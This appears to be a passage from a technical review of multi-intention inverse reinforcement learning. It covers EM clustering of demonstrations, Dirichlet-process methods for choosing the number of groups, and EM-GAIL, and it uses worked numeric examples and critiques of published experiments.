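Keeping the C trips split gives each group the right number of second choices. If we instead assigned every trip entirely to its likelier group and gave the tied C trips to the hurried users, the careful group would contain only B trips. Maximum likelihood would then increase that group's weights without limit, as if careful users never chose anything else.

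When a demonstration is ambiguous, the probability that it belongs to a group depends on that group's share of users. If 90% of users were hurried, a single trip along C would have a 90% chance of coming from a hurried user. Other choices in the same demonstration can also show which group it belongs to. If someone takes C one day and A the next, and we record both trips as one demonstration, multiplying the trips' probabilities places it in the hurried group with probability 0.9997.

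For this reason, long demonstrations rarely stay ambiguous. If each step is only 10% more probable under one reward than under another, sixty steps give odds of about 300 to 1. But if the model of how people choose actions is wrong, EM can assign a demonstration to the wrong group with equally high probability.

### The puddle and highway tests

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on their five-by-five puddle grid, where one simulated expert always avoided the puddles and another ignored them. They used five trajectories from the first expert and seven from the second, and allowed five groups. After ten rounds of EM, the five groups had only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. One trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles could plausibly have come from either expert, and after the first round EM gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the one who avoided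 them.

If two groups have identical weights, the E step divides each demonstration between them in proportion to their shares, and the mixture predicts the same behaviour as it would without the duplicate. But we can't infer the number of kinds of user from the number of groups, and here the researchers matched the groups to the experts by hand. The test was also easy, because it had only two experts, who differed on a single feature.

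The simulated highway, where one person acted out four driving styles, was harder. The training drives lasted between ten seconds and two minutes, and the researchers allowed six groups. For a new drive, the learner used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each group and planned with a blend of the groups' rewards. This worked better than either pooling all the drives or ignoring the earlier ones.

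The evaluation covered only Student, one of the four styles, and didn't test whether the groups matched the styles. A learner could do well on it while mixing up the two styles that hit every car.

### Why the M step accepts almost any IRL method

The E step only needs the M step to provide a probability for each action in each state, so the M step can use any IRL method that accepts weighted demonstrations and returns a reward from which we can compute a policy. It can also use methods that copy behaviour without inferring a reward, and each group then has a policy instead of reward weights. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven methods for the M step.

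The likelihood is guaranteed never to fall only if the M step raises it, and not all of the seven preserve this guarantee because some have other aims, such as outperforming the demonstrator. The difference was large. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reran the highway test with 12 drives of 60 steps, three in each style, and up to five groups. The table gives the average EVD for Student over ten runs, where lower is better.

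| Method | Mean EVD |
|---|---|
| Grouping with maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.32 |
| Grouping with maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.44 |
| Grouping with the best of the other five methods | 1.37 |
| One reward for all 12 drives | 1.45 |
| Grouping with the remaining four methods | 1.50 to 1.78 |

Maximum causal entropy IRL is a version of maximum-entropy IRL for environments with random transitions. With the right M step, grouping cut the loss to less than a quarter of the pooled fit's, but with four of the seven methods it was no better than pooling. The test covered only Student, and every style was equally represented in the training data. Vroman says that the method generally behaved well when the data were representative of each group, so it is unclear how the method handles a style that rarely appears.

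### Why EM gets stuck

Vroman lists simplicity and numerical stability among EM's advantages, but warns that it usually finds a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one. EM only moves uphill from its starting point, and it uses the current groups to estimate the rewards that determine the next groups.

In the extreme case, every group starts with the same weights. Each demonstration is then divided among the groups in proportion to their shares, so the M step fits every group to the same mixture of data. All the groups end up with the pooled reward, and no later round can separate them.

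A random start avoids an exact tie, but EM can still settle on the wrong rewards. Suppose our two groups start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which lean in the right directions but too weakly, and every demonstration is a single trip. The E step puts A trips in the first group with probability 0.88. The M step moves the weights to (2.04, 1.84) and (1.84, 2.04), and EM stops there. Together, the two groups reproduce the overall shares of A, B and C exactly, so no other solution, including the true one, has a higher likelihood. Yet if B closed, the second group's reward would predict that its members take A 94.7% of the time, while careful users take it 4.7% of the time.

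This failure comes from the data. A single choice from a single menu can't show whether the people who chose speed would ever choose comfort. If each demonstration instead contains three trips by the same person, EM gets from the same starting point to (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90) in two rounds. (Both calculations assume so many demonstrations that the observed shares match the true ones.)

Longer demonstrations don't remove the problem in general. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that EM on simulated data often settled on solutions with nearly equal likelihoods but rewards of very different quality. This undermines the usual remedy of running EM from many random starts and keeping the result with the highest likelihood.

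### Starting from groups in feature space

Their alternative is to choose the starting values with a quick clustering of the demonstrations. They add up each demonstration's features, with discounting, to represent it as a single point. Then they run k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The size of each cluster gives its starting share. For the starting weights, they either fit IRL to the cluster or use the cluster's average feature totals. They then run EM from these starting values.

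The average serves as a rough set of weights because it gives high scores to trajectories that resemble the cluster. In our example, the A trips are at (10, 0) and the B trips are at (0, 10), so k-means separates them immediately.

Snoswell and colleagues prove a guarantee for the version that uses averages, with maximum-entropy IRL as the model. The guarantee requires the groups to be well separated. When the feature totals of one typical demonstration serve as reward weights for scoring every possible trajectory, each typical trajectory from the same group must outscore every trajectory outside the group by at least some margin d. For instance, with A's features as weights, A scores 100, C scores 40 and B scores 0. Typical trajectories must also lie close together relative to the margin. A minority of atypical ones may break the rule, but only by a limited amount.

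The guarantee also requires the clustering to be mostly right, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of each cluster being typical of the matching group. Under these assumptions, the memberships change at the next E step by an average of at most

ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1) / (B + K − 1)

where B grows roughly exponentially with the margin. The change for one demonstration is the sum of |new z − old z| over the groups, so a value of 2 means that it has switched groups completely. With three groups, δ = 0.05 and B = 100, ε is about 0.14.

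The paper calls such a start "near-optimal", but the theorem only limits how far the next round would move it. By this definition, a start in which every group has the pooled reward is perfect, because the memberships don't move at all. The assumption that the clustering is mostly right excludes such bad starts, but we can't check that assumption without labels.

### Scoring a whole set of rewards

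Ordinary EVD compares one learned reward with one true reward. A grouping method produces several, in no particular order and perhaps in the wrong number. Snoswell and colleagues therefore define a generalized EVD, which pairs learned rewards with true ones in the most favourable way:

minimize Σ_ij m_ij · EVD(i, j)

Here m_ij is the fraction of the population that has true reward i and gets learned reward j. The sum of m_ij over the learned rewards must equal the true share of group i, and the sum over the true rewards must equal the learned share of group j. Finding the best m_ij is a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard software solves quickly.

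Suppose EM finds the rewards of hurried and careful users exactly but estimates their shares as 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 each. Then 20% of the population are careful users who get the hurried reward. Each loses 8, since A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 9, so the generalized EVD is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A single pooled reward that sends everyone along A gives a generalized EVD of 4. Splitting the hurried group into two identical halves doesn't increase the generalized EVD, which makes sense if we only care about how well the system serves people.

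The measure uses the most favourable pairing, so it can't detect a system that learns the right rewards but assigns them to the wrong people. The researchers therefore also report ANID, a grouping error related to NMI that corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when the groups are perfect.

Their main test is a simulated grid in which a traveller has to cross lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass. There are three kinds of traveller, and each gets a penalty of 1 per step on its favourite material and 10 per step on the others. The researchers gave EM 100 demonstrations and the correct number of groups, and repeated the test on 100 random grids.

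| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Generalized EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, then IRL | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| k-means, then averages | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True groups supplied | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The likelihoods on new demonstrations are too close to tell the methods apart, but the random start has over three times the grouping error of the best method and nearly twice the loss (6.75 against 3.70). The evidence for the difference in loss is weaker than these averages suggest, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Even with the true groups supplied (last row), the loss was 3.65, so the loss that remains after a good start comes from estimating the rewards, not from grouping.

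With more randomness in the movements, the groups overlapped more in feature space and every method got worse, though starting with k-means usually still worked best. It also did better than starting with a Gaussian mixture, which splits memberships. This is consistent with leaving ambiguous demonstrations split between groups, because EM splits them again in its first E step. But on a simpler puddle problem with two intentions, where the input already identified which trajectories came from the same agent, starting with k-means did not significantly improve the results.

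They also used the method on GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, on a network of 292,604 road segments. With three groups, starting from k-means and then running IRL took about 68 minutes, compared with 198 for a random start, and reached about the same likelihood. The version that used averages took longer than the random start, which they attribute to poor separation between the groups. They report that 85–90% of drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits, but the method groups trips rather than drivers, so these are shares of trips.

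The Porto experiment shows that grouping is feasible on a real road network, but nobody knows the true groups there. The experiment also doesn't compare three rewards with one, so we still don't know whether separate rewards would predict a fleet's routes better than a shared one, the question raised by Ziebart and colleagues' work on Pittsburgh taxis.

### Grouping students by how they choose to study

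All these methods must work out what a person with given weights would do, which usually means solving for Q in a known environment. That's hard when the state is a long list of continuous measurements and nobody has a model of how it changes. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) addresses this problem for students using tutoring software, in a study first published as a conference paper in 2024.

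The method keeps the E step and replaces the M step with energy-based distribution matching (EDM). For each group, EDM trains a neural network f that assigns a number to each action in each state. The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(f(s,a)), with f replacing βQ in the usual rule. Training raises the probability of the choices students made. It also raises the probability of the states they reached, using Σ_a exp(f(s,a)) as the unnormalized probability of visiting state s. EDM can therefore learn from where students' choices led without a model of the environment.

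The result is a policy for each group, with no reward weights to inspect. Islam interprets the groups as students with different reward functions, but two students could also choose differently because one is more skilled or understands the software better.

The data came from undergraduates learning probability. They could solve each of twelve training problems alone, study it as a worked example, or work through it with the tutor. The software recorded 142 features of each student's situation, including time per step, hints used and the percentage of correct entries. Apprenticeship learning assumes competent demonstrators, so of the 128 students in two spring semesters, Islam kept the 53 who had moved to a higher performance band between the pre-test and post-test or had stayed in the top one.

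EM found four groups, with 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. In five-fold cross-validation, the grouped method predicted 79.5% of students' choices, and EDM with a single policy predicted 73.7%. Three other imitation methods predicted 35–39%, while random guessing among three options would get about 33%. So most of the improvement over those methods came from EDM, and grouping added about six percentage points. The difference between grouped and single-policy EDM was statistically significant on both measures that Islam tested.

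In a stricter test, the model learned from 24 students from 2021 and predicted the choices of 29 students from 2022. Accuracy was 74.5% with grouping and 66.9% without. This time EM found five groups, two of which had only two students each in the training data. The 2022 students were spread across the groups in proportions similar to those of the 2021 students (p = 0.55), but with so few students the comparison could have detected only a large change.

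These are the study's best signs that the groups capture something real. However, Islam doesn't explain how the method chose a group for each student in the test data. If the E step used the same choices the model then had to predict, the grouped method had an advantage that single-policy EDM lacked. A fairer test would choose the group from a student's first few problems and score predictions only on the later ones.

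The groups also showed no significant differences in post-test scores, learning gains or training time. This is weak evidence against the grouping because the study included only students who had done well, but we don't know whether group membership matters for learning. Islam reports the groups' sizes and outcomes but not what each group tended to choose, so it's hard to judge whether the groups correspond to recognizable goals, such as learning as much as possible or finishing quickly.

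The same method had mixed results on three sets of hospital records about preventing septic shock. One measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Grouping raised it from 0.64 to 0.78 on the first set and from 0.55 to 0.61 on the second, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.60 on the third. Islam attributes the weaker results to the second and third sets being smaller. In a classroom trial with 104 students, also described in the dissertation, a policy learned with EDM improved test scores over a baseline without adaptive guidance. But the trial didn't compare grouped and ungrouped policies, so it doesn't show whether grouping helps students learn.

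## How is the number of groups found?

Maximizing the likelihood alone can't determine K, the number of groups EM fits, because allowing one more group never lowers the best achievable likelihood. Choosing K therefore requires another criterion that counts against extra groups.

Choi and Kim's 2012 method infers the number of groups along with the rewards. It uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which puts a prior over groupings without fixing the number of groups in advance, so any demonstration can join an existing group or start a new one.

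### A rule for joining or starting a group

Take one demonstration τ out of the data and leave all the others in their current groups. The probability that τ belongs to existing group k is proportional to

n_k × P(τ | w_k)

and the probability that it starts a new group is proportional to

α × (the average of P(τ | w) over the prior on w)

Here n_k is the number of other demonstrations in group k, w_k is that group's reward weights, and α is a positive number called the concentration parameter. A demonstration is therefore more likely to join a large group, but only if that group's reward explains it reasonably well. The part without the likelihoods is called the Chinese restaurant process, after a story in which each customer joins a table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one.

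The rule comes from an ordinary mixture of K groups whose shares have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter α/K. With M demonstrations in all, the prior probability that τ belongs to group k is (n_k + α/K)/(M − 1 + α). As K goes to infinity, α/K goes to zero, so the probability for each occupied group becomes n_k/(M − 1 + α). The remaining probability, α/(M − 1 + α), is the chance that τ belongs to one of the infinitely many empty groups.

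We can work through one assignment with the three routes, putting C at (6, 6). Six demonstrations are in a hurried group with weights (0.9, 0.1) and three are in a careful group with weights (0.1, 0.9). The tenth demonstration consists of three trips along C. Both groups take C with probability 0.047, so each gives the three trips a probability of 0.00011. For a new group, suppose that the weights sum to one and that every speed weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaged over this prior, the three trips have a probability of 0.044. With α = 1, the result is:

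| Choice | n_k or α | Probability of the trips | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the hurried group | 6 | 0.00011 | 1.4% |
| Join the careful group | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.7% |
| Start a new group | 1 | 0.044 | 97.9% |

If the demonstration were a single trip along C, the three probabilities would be 43%, 21% and 36%, so one odd trip is weak evidence for a third kind of user.

### Sampling groupings and rewards together

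The average over the prior is easy to compute with two features but hard in a real problem. Choi and Kim avoid computing it by using a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which proposes random changes to the current solution and accepts or rejects each one. Over many rounds, it visits solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

Each round has two parts. First, for every demonstration, the sampler proposes a group using only the sizes n_k and α. If the proposal is a new group, it draws that group's weights at random from the prior. It accepts the move with probability

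min(1, P(τ | proposed weights) / P(τ | current weights))

The group sizes don't appear in this ratio because they already determined how often the sampler makes each proposal.

In our example, suppose the demonstration with three C trips is in the hurried group. The sampler proposes a new group one time in ten. If it draws a speed weight of 0.4 for the new group, the trips have a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.00011, so it accepts the proposal. If it draws a speed weight of 0, the trips are less probable than they were in the hurried group, and it accepts 5% of the time.

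In the second part, the sampler updates the weights of each group. It takes a small step in the direction that increases the product of the demonstrations' likelihood and the prior, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the result. This takes much less computation than EM, which solves a full IRL problem for every group in every round. On a small grid with ten trajectories per reward, Choi and Kim's sampler converged in far less computing time than EM.

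The output is a collection of samples, each with its own grouping, number of groups and rewards. If 80% of the samples have three groups and 20% have four, those are the posterior probabilities of three and four.

For a new trajectory, Choi and Kim reuse these samples instead of starting again. The trajectory may come from any group already found or from a new reward, so they estimate its weights as

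(1/Z) [α P(τ | ŵ) ŵ + Σ_k n_k P(τ | w_k) w_k]

where Z makes the coefficients sum to one and the sum over groups is averaged over the samples. The weights ŵ are the ones that best explain the new trajectory and the prior, ignoring everyone else. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' blend of rewards assumes that the newcomer belongs to one of the groups. The first term removes that assumption.

Using ŵ is a shortcut that replaces an average over all possible new rewards with the best-fitting reward. For a newcomer who takes a single trip along C, it raises the probability of a new group from 36% to 57%. The estimated speed weight changes only from 0.59 to 0.56, and a system planning with either estimate would choose C.

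### The highway and Mario tests

Choi and Kim's main comparison used a simulated three-lane highway and three artificial drivers. Two had the objective of driving fast and avoiding collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third driver's objective was to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table shows averages over ten data sets, with "new EVD" measured on further trajectories from one of the same drivers.

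| Method | Groups found | Average EVD | New EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate fit for each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of groups, K = 3. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it often merged distinct drivers, and its loss was almost nine times the loss without grouping. With K = 6, it usually used about three groups. Choi and Kim attribute EM's poor results to local optima. So even someone who knows how many kinds of user there are may get better results by allowing EM more groups than that.

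The Dirichlet process cut the loss by about a third compared with separate fits, a difference well outside the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. Its advantage over EM with K = 6 is less certain because EM's standard error was large. EM also fitted the rewards by maximum likelihood, without a prior, so the two methods differ in more than how they set the number of groups. The new trajectories in the test all came from the three known drivers, so the test didn't check whether the method can detect a new driver with a new reward.

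On the small grid, which had three randomly generated rewards, neither grouping method could sort the trajectories reliably when there were few per reward, and both did about as well as separate fits. With more trajectories per reward, both beat separate fits, and the Dirichlet process beat EM whether K was 3, 6 or 9.

Choi and Kim also collected three trajectories from each of four players of *Mario Bros*. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the player they called Speedy Gonzales avoided both. The method found five groups:

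| Trajectories in the group | Weight on killing | Weight on coins |
|---|---|---|
| Three by the expert, one by the coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two by the coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two by the enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| One by the enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Three by Speedy Gonzales | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Choi and Kim count one error, the placement of one of the coin collector's trajectories in the expert's group. Splitting the enemy killer's trajectories into two groups is a smaller departure from the true grouping, since both groups' rewards favour killing enemies and penalize collecting coins. In new levels, though, a policy using the larger group's reward killed 2.8 enemies on average, while one using the single trajectory's reward killed 1.9. EM did worse even after 100 restarts. With K = 4, it put two of the coin collector's three trajectories in the expert's group.

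### Growing a neural network one intention at a time

Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of features that a researcher has chosen. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a neural network that learns the features as well as the weights. A base network shared by all intentions turns a description of the state into features φ. Each intention has its own "head", a small set of weights w that turns those features into a reward. The heads in the paper's experiments are linear, so the reward there is still w · φ, but with a learned φ.

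The number of heads changes during training. For each demonstration, the algorithm creates a spare head with random weights and computes the policy that its reward implies. It then uses the same n_k and α rule to compute the probability that the demonstration belongs to each existing head or to the spare one, and picks a head at random according to those probabilities. If it picks the spare head, it adds that head to the network. It then deletes any head without demonstrations and adjusts the weights to make the current demonstration more probable. Because every demonstration trains the base network, an intention with few demonstrations can use features learned from the others.

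This is a form of EM in which a random draw replaces the exact E step. Bighashdel and colleagues argue that full Bayesian sampling would be too slow with so many network weights. They also tried proposing one head at a time and accepting or rejecting it, as Choi and Kim do. Each round was faster, but this method needed more rounds and was slower overall.

The tests used three simulated grids. In the two harder ones, the reward depends on the colours of nearby objects in a way that no weighted sum of the basic features can express. In one of these, each cell is one of three kinds, depending on how many neighbouring cells have a certain colour. Each intention assigns rewards of +5, 0 and −10 to the three kinds in a different order, which allows six intentions. With demonstrations only eight steps long, the new method had a much lower EVD than EM or Choi and Kim's method, including on new random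 grids.

Much of that advantage comes from learning nonlinear rewards, which neither competing method could do. The test also suits a shared base network, because all six intentions depend on the same three kinds of cell and differ only in the reward they assign to each.

A fairer test of how well the method infers the number of groups compared it with versions of itself fixed at two or five heads. As the true number of intentions varied from one to six, the fixed versions did worse whenever they had too many or too few heads, while the adaptive version was much less sensitive to the true number. It was sensitive to α, however. With three true intentions, EVD was lowest when α was between 0.5 and 1. Smaller values produced fewer intentions and larger values produced more, and both increased EVD.

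### Trading accuracy against distinct groups

Another approach is to try different numbers of groups and score the results. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, do this with data labelled by user. They learn a shared reward vector with one component for each value, such as comfort or saving money. Each group weights these components differently, using positive weights that sum to one. In training, they prioritise matching the components to what people say each value means over finding good groups and weights.

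A grouping gets two scores, representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over people. Conciseness measures how different the groups are. It is the share of comparisons on which two groups' weights imply different choices, taken for the pair that differs least. If three groups differ pairwise on 45%, 40% and 5% of comparisons, conciseness is 0.05, because two of the groups are nearly duplicates. Conciseness isn't defined for a single group.

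The 2025 study looks for the grouping with the highest value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

In a follow-up on decisions that unfold over many steps, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) instead look for the lowest value of

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

These scores can lead to different numbers of groups. Suppose three groups have a representativeness of 0.845 and a conciseness of 0.429. Adding a fourth would raise representativeness to 0.90, but because it resembles an existing group, conciseness would fall to 0.05. The 2025 score would worsen from 2.77 to 0.50, so it would favour three groups, while the 2026 score, where lower is better, would improve from 0.108 to 0.095 and favour four.

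In the 2025 study, 388 train travellers in Switzerland each made nine choices between two routes that differed in time, cost, number of changes and how often the trains ran. Representativeness was 0.807 with one set of weights for everyone, 0.815 with two groups and 0.845 with three. With three groups, about 262 travellers put most weight on comfort, 88 on time and 38 on cost.

The researchers chose three groups themselves. When they allowed the algorithm a maximum of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12 groups, it always used the maximum. They attribute this to the step that assigns each traveller to the best-fitting group. Two groups had the best score, but the researchers chose three because two hardly improved on one.

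The gain from one group to three is about a third of a choice per traveller. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe no held-out choices, so the same nine choices were used both to place a traveller in a group and to measure how well the group fitted. Picking the best of three sets of weights for each person would improve the fit somewhat even if everyone had the same priorities and chose with some noise. Better evidence that the groups are real comes from information the algorithm didn't use. About 23% of the group that valued time were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the group that valued cost, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall, though in a group of 38 that is only about six people.

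The appendix also reports a single reward for all travellers that predicted 96.4% of choices. It used the same kind of network, but its components didn't have to match the stated meanings of time, cost and comfort. So much of the misfit when all travellers are put in one group may have come from how the researchers defined the values rather than from disagreement between travellers. We can't be sure, because such a flexible network may have partly memorized the choices.

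Both societies in the 2026 study were synthetic, so the true groups were known. In one, 15 simulated firefighters had five different sets of weights on following professional practice and saving lives at all costs. The algorithm could use up to ten groups, but it found four in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. In the other society, 28 simulated agents had 14 different sets of weights on how a car should balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort, and the algorithm found between four and six groups. Representativeness on comparisons not used in training was 0.968 for the firefighters and 0.908 for the car agents.

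The second algorithm found far fewer than 14 groups but still predicted about nine in ten comparisons. These groups may be a reasonable summary, since agents with slightly different weights usually agree. In some runs, two groups with different preferences led to the same policy, so separating them was redundant for planning.

### Do the data determine the number?

Choi and Kim say that their method learns an appropriate number of groups from the data. This is true in that nobody has to supply K, but the prior still influences the answer. Before seeing any behaviour, a Dirichlet process expects M demonstrations to form

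α/α + α/(α + 1) + ... + α/(α + M − 1)

groups. With α = 1, that is 2.9 groups for 10 demonstrations, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The model therefore assumes that new kinds of user will keep appearing, at a slowing rate.

Bighashdel and colleagues tested values of α on 48 demonstrations with three true intentions. The method worked best with α between 0.5 and 1, which corresponds to a prior expectation of 2.9 to 4.5 groups, already close to the right answer.

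Other results are more encouraging. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined the same prior with maximum-entropy IRL and tested it on 25 aggressive and 25 evasive simulated drives. Any α from 3 to 10 gave similar results. With 50 demonstrations, the expected number of groups under the prior is 9 to 18 for those values, but in a grid version of the task the method settled on two within 20 rounds. The data can therefore outweigh the prior when each demonstration contains enough evidence. As in the highway test, EM with the correct K = 2 often put every drive in one group. Starting with too many groups seems to help the nonparametric method avoid this.

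The number of groups also depends on the prior on the rewards, and a vaguer prior leads to fewer groups. In the worked example, the speed weight of a new group could be anything from 0 to 1. If we let it range from −4.5 to 5.5, nearly all the added values make trips along C very unlikely, so the average probability of the three trips falls from 0.044 to 0.0044. The probability of a new group then drops from 98% to 82%, as if we had cut α to 0.1.

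More data won't necessarily correct the estimated number of groups. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, study a simple case in which every observation comes from one normal distribution and the mixture uses normal distributions with the correct variance. As the number of observations grows, the posterior probability that there is one group, the correct number, goes to 0.

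A longer analysis, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), traces the problem mainly to how the prior treats groupings of different sizes, rather than to the slow growth in the expected number. When n people could all share one group, the prior odds of splitting off a particular person instead are α to n − 1. Any of the n people could be the one split off, so the odds that somebody is alone are about α to 1, however large n is. Observing people's behaviour doesn't rule out the split either. The shared reward explains most people's choices better than an unknown new one would, but it explains a few unusual people's choices much worse. If the shared reward is exactly right, the likelihood ratios in favour of splitting average 1, so the posterior odds also stay around α to 1 and there is always a good chance of a small extra group.

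*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports the same pattern in simulations. The data came from four components, but a Dirichlet process mixture still tended to find too many with 500 observations. The extra groups were small, and condensing all the sampled groupings into one representative grouping removed them, provided that it used a suitable measure of distance between groupings.

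Another remedy is to put a prior directly on the number of groups, which gives the right number with enough data if the model of each group is correct. According to *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), a prior on α can also help, as can merging or removing groups after the fit. But the same paper cites a result that if the model of each group is wrong, even a method with a prior on the number of groups will keep adding groups as the data grow.

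For IRL, the model of each group is always at least slightly wrong. Under this model, everyone in the group has identical weights, the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, and people choose with one particular kind of noise. With enough data, any systematic departure from these assumptions can show up as another group. A missing feature could produce an extra group, as the train travellers' results suggest. The number of groups therefore depends partly on the model, and it's more useful to ask whether an extra group improves predictions for its members than whether it really exists.

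### The fate of rare users

Under the assignment rule, an unusual person needs to supply more data to get their own group as the population grows. In the worked example, someone who took C three times started a new group with probability 98%. With 900 other demonstrations instead of nine, in the same proportions and with α still at 1, the probability would be 31%. Most of the time the method would put this person with hurried or careful users, whose rewards explain the trips badly. If the person took C five times instead of three, the probability would return to 98%.

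It helps if a similar user came earlier. If one of the 900 is alone in a group with weights (0.5, 0.5), a newcomer with three trips along C has a 58% probability of joining that group and a 13% probability of starting a new one.

Scores that average over people are not much better at protecting small minorities. A grouping that wrongly predicted every choice of four of the 388 train travellers would lose only 0.01 in representativeness. Giving those four their own group could raise representativeness by at most 0.01, and the loss of conciseness could outweigh that gain if their weights resembled another group's.

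Removing small groups after the fit can make this worse, because a spurious group and a rare kind of user may look alike. When Rajasekaran and colleagues ran their test in a more realistic driving simulator, they expected two groups and found five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. They regard the ten drives in the three smallest groups as inconsistent output from the program that generated them, and count it as an advantage that the method set them aside. This is reasonable, since they designed only two styles of driving. With real users, however, the group of one might be a passenger with a back injury who needs an unusually gentle ride. We can check whether that group's reward predicts the same passenger's next trips better than a larger group's reward does, but only if we know who made each trip.

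## What if a user fits no single group?

The grouping methods described so far assume that each demonstration follows one reward from start to finish and that everyone in a group has the same reward weights. Ordinary users don't always fit these assumptions, and researchers have built different models to relax them.

### When the same behaviour fits several intentions

Suppose three drivers set off along the same road for three different destinations. Their actions are identical until the first exit. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives this example and calls a state and action that several intentions have in common a "shared pair".

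Shared pairs do little harm when EM treats each trip as a unit, because the later part of the trip shows where the driver was going. They do more harm in methods that score each step separately. Many of these methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy generates behaviour and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from a demonstrator. The policy's reward for a step is −log(1 − D), which rises with D. Once the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations, D is 1/2 and the reward for each step is log 2, or about 0.69.

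InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two equivalent methods from 2017, extend GAIL to several intentions by giving the policy an intention i as an extra input. To keep the intentions distinct, they add λ log P(i | s,a) to the reward, where P is the estimated probability that the step served intention i. While the routes to three destinations share a road, P is 1/3 for each destination even if the policy imitates perfectly, so the added term lowers the reward by about 1.1λ at every step. Once the routes separate, P is 1 and the penalty disappears. The policy therefore has a reason to leave the shared road earlier than the demonstrators did.

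Bighashdel and colleagues propose EM-GAIL, which compares each step only with what people do when they have that particular intention. Every round has three parts:

1. A "posterior network" learns to recognize intentions from the policy's own behaviour, where the intention is known. It then estimates P(i | s,a) for the demonstrations.
2. The discriminator learns to tell real steps from generated ones separately for each intention, counting each real step in proportion to these probabilities.
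3. The policy trains on the reward −log(1 − D) for the intention it is following.

They prove that, at the optimum, a shared step earns the same 0.69 however many intentions share it.

The tests used simulated robots, including an arm that reaches for one of several coloured balls. With two balls, EM-GAIL assigned 99.2% of the demonstrated steps to the right intention and InfoGAIL assigned 98.3%. With four balls, where the movements overlap more, EM-GAIL assigned 96.8% correctly and InfoGAIL 52.4%. When the researchers moved two destinations closer together in a simulated driving task, InfoGAIL performed adequately until the overlap became severe, while EM-GAIL's performance hardly changed. All the demonstrators were artificial, and the researchers supplied the number of intentions.

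Like Islam's method for students, EM-GAIL needs no model of the environment, but it also doesn't produce a usable description of what people want. If D is 1/2 for every demonstrated step, all those steps have the same reward. That is enough to imitate the drivers, but not to predict which route they would take if a road closed.

### When the reward changes along the way

EM-GAIL also classifies each step on its own, even though a driver who was heading for one destination a moment ago is probably still heading there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) uses this continuity. In its model, a person has one of K rewards at each step, and T(j, s, k) is the probability of switching from reward j to reward k in state s.

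Suppose a driver makes four trips, recorded as one demonstration, and chooses routes A, A, B and B from the earlier example with C at (4, 4). The probability of this sequence is about one in nine million for a hurried user and the same for a careful user. EM therefore gives each group a probability of 0.5, although neither explains the behaviour. If we allow a 10% chance of switching groups between trips, the probability of the sequence rises to 0.039, nearly all of it from a driver who was hurried for two trips and careful for the next two. Steady behaviour then becomes somewhat less likely, with the probability of A four times in a row falling from 0.49 to 0.35.

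Nguyen and colleagues fit the model with EM. The E step computes the probability of each reward at each step, using the actions before and after it. The M step refits the rewards and the switching probabilities separately. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most likely sequence of hidden states, then divides each trajectory into segments with different rewards.

EM grouping is the special case in which no user switches rewards. If T(k, s, k) = 1 for every reward k and state s, any sequence that contains a switch has probability zero. Only K sequences remain, one for each reward, so the model reduces to the mixture that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit. The probability of starting with reward k becomes the share of group k.

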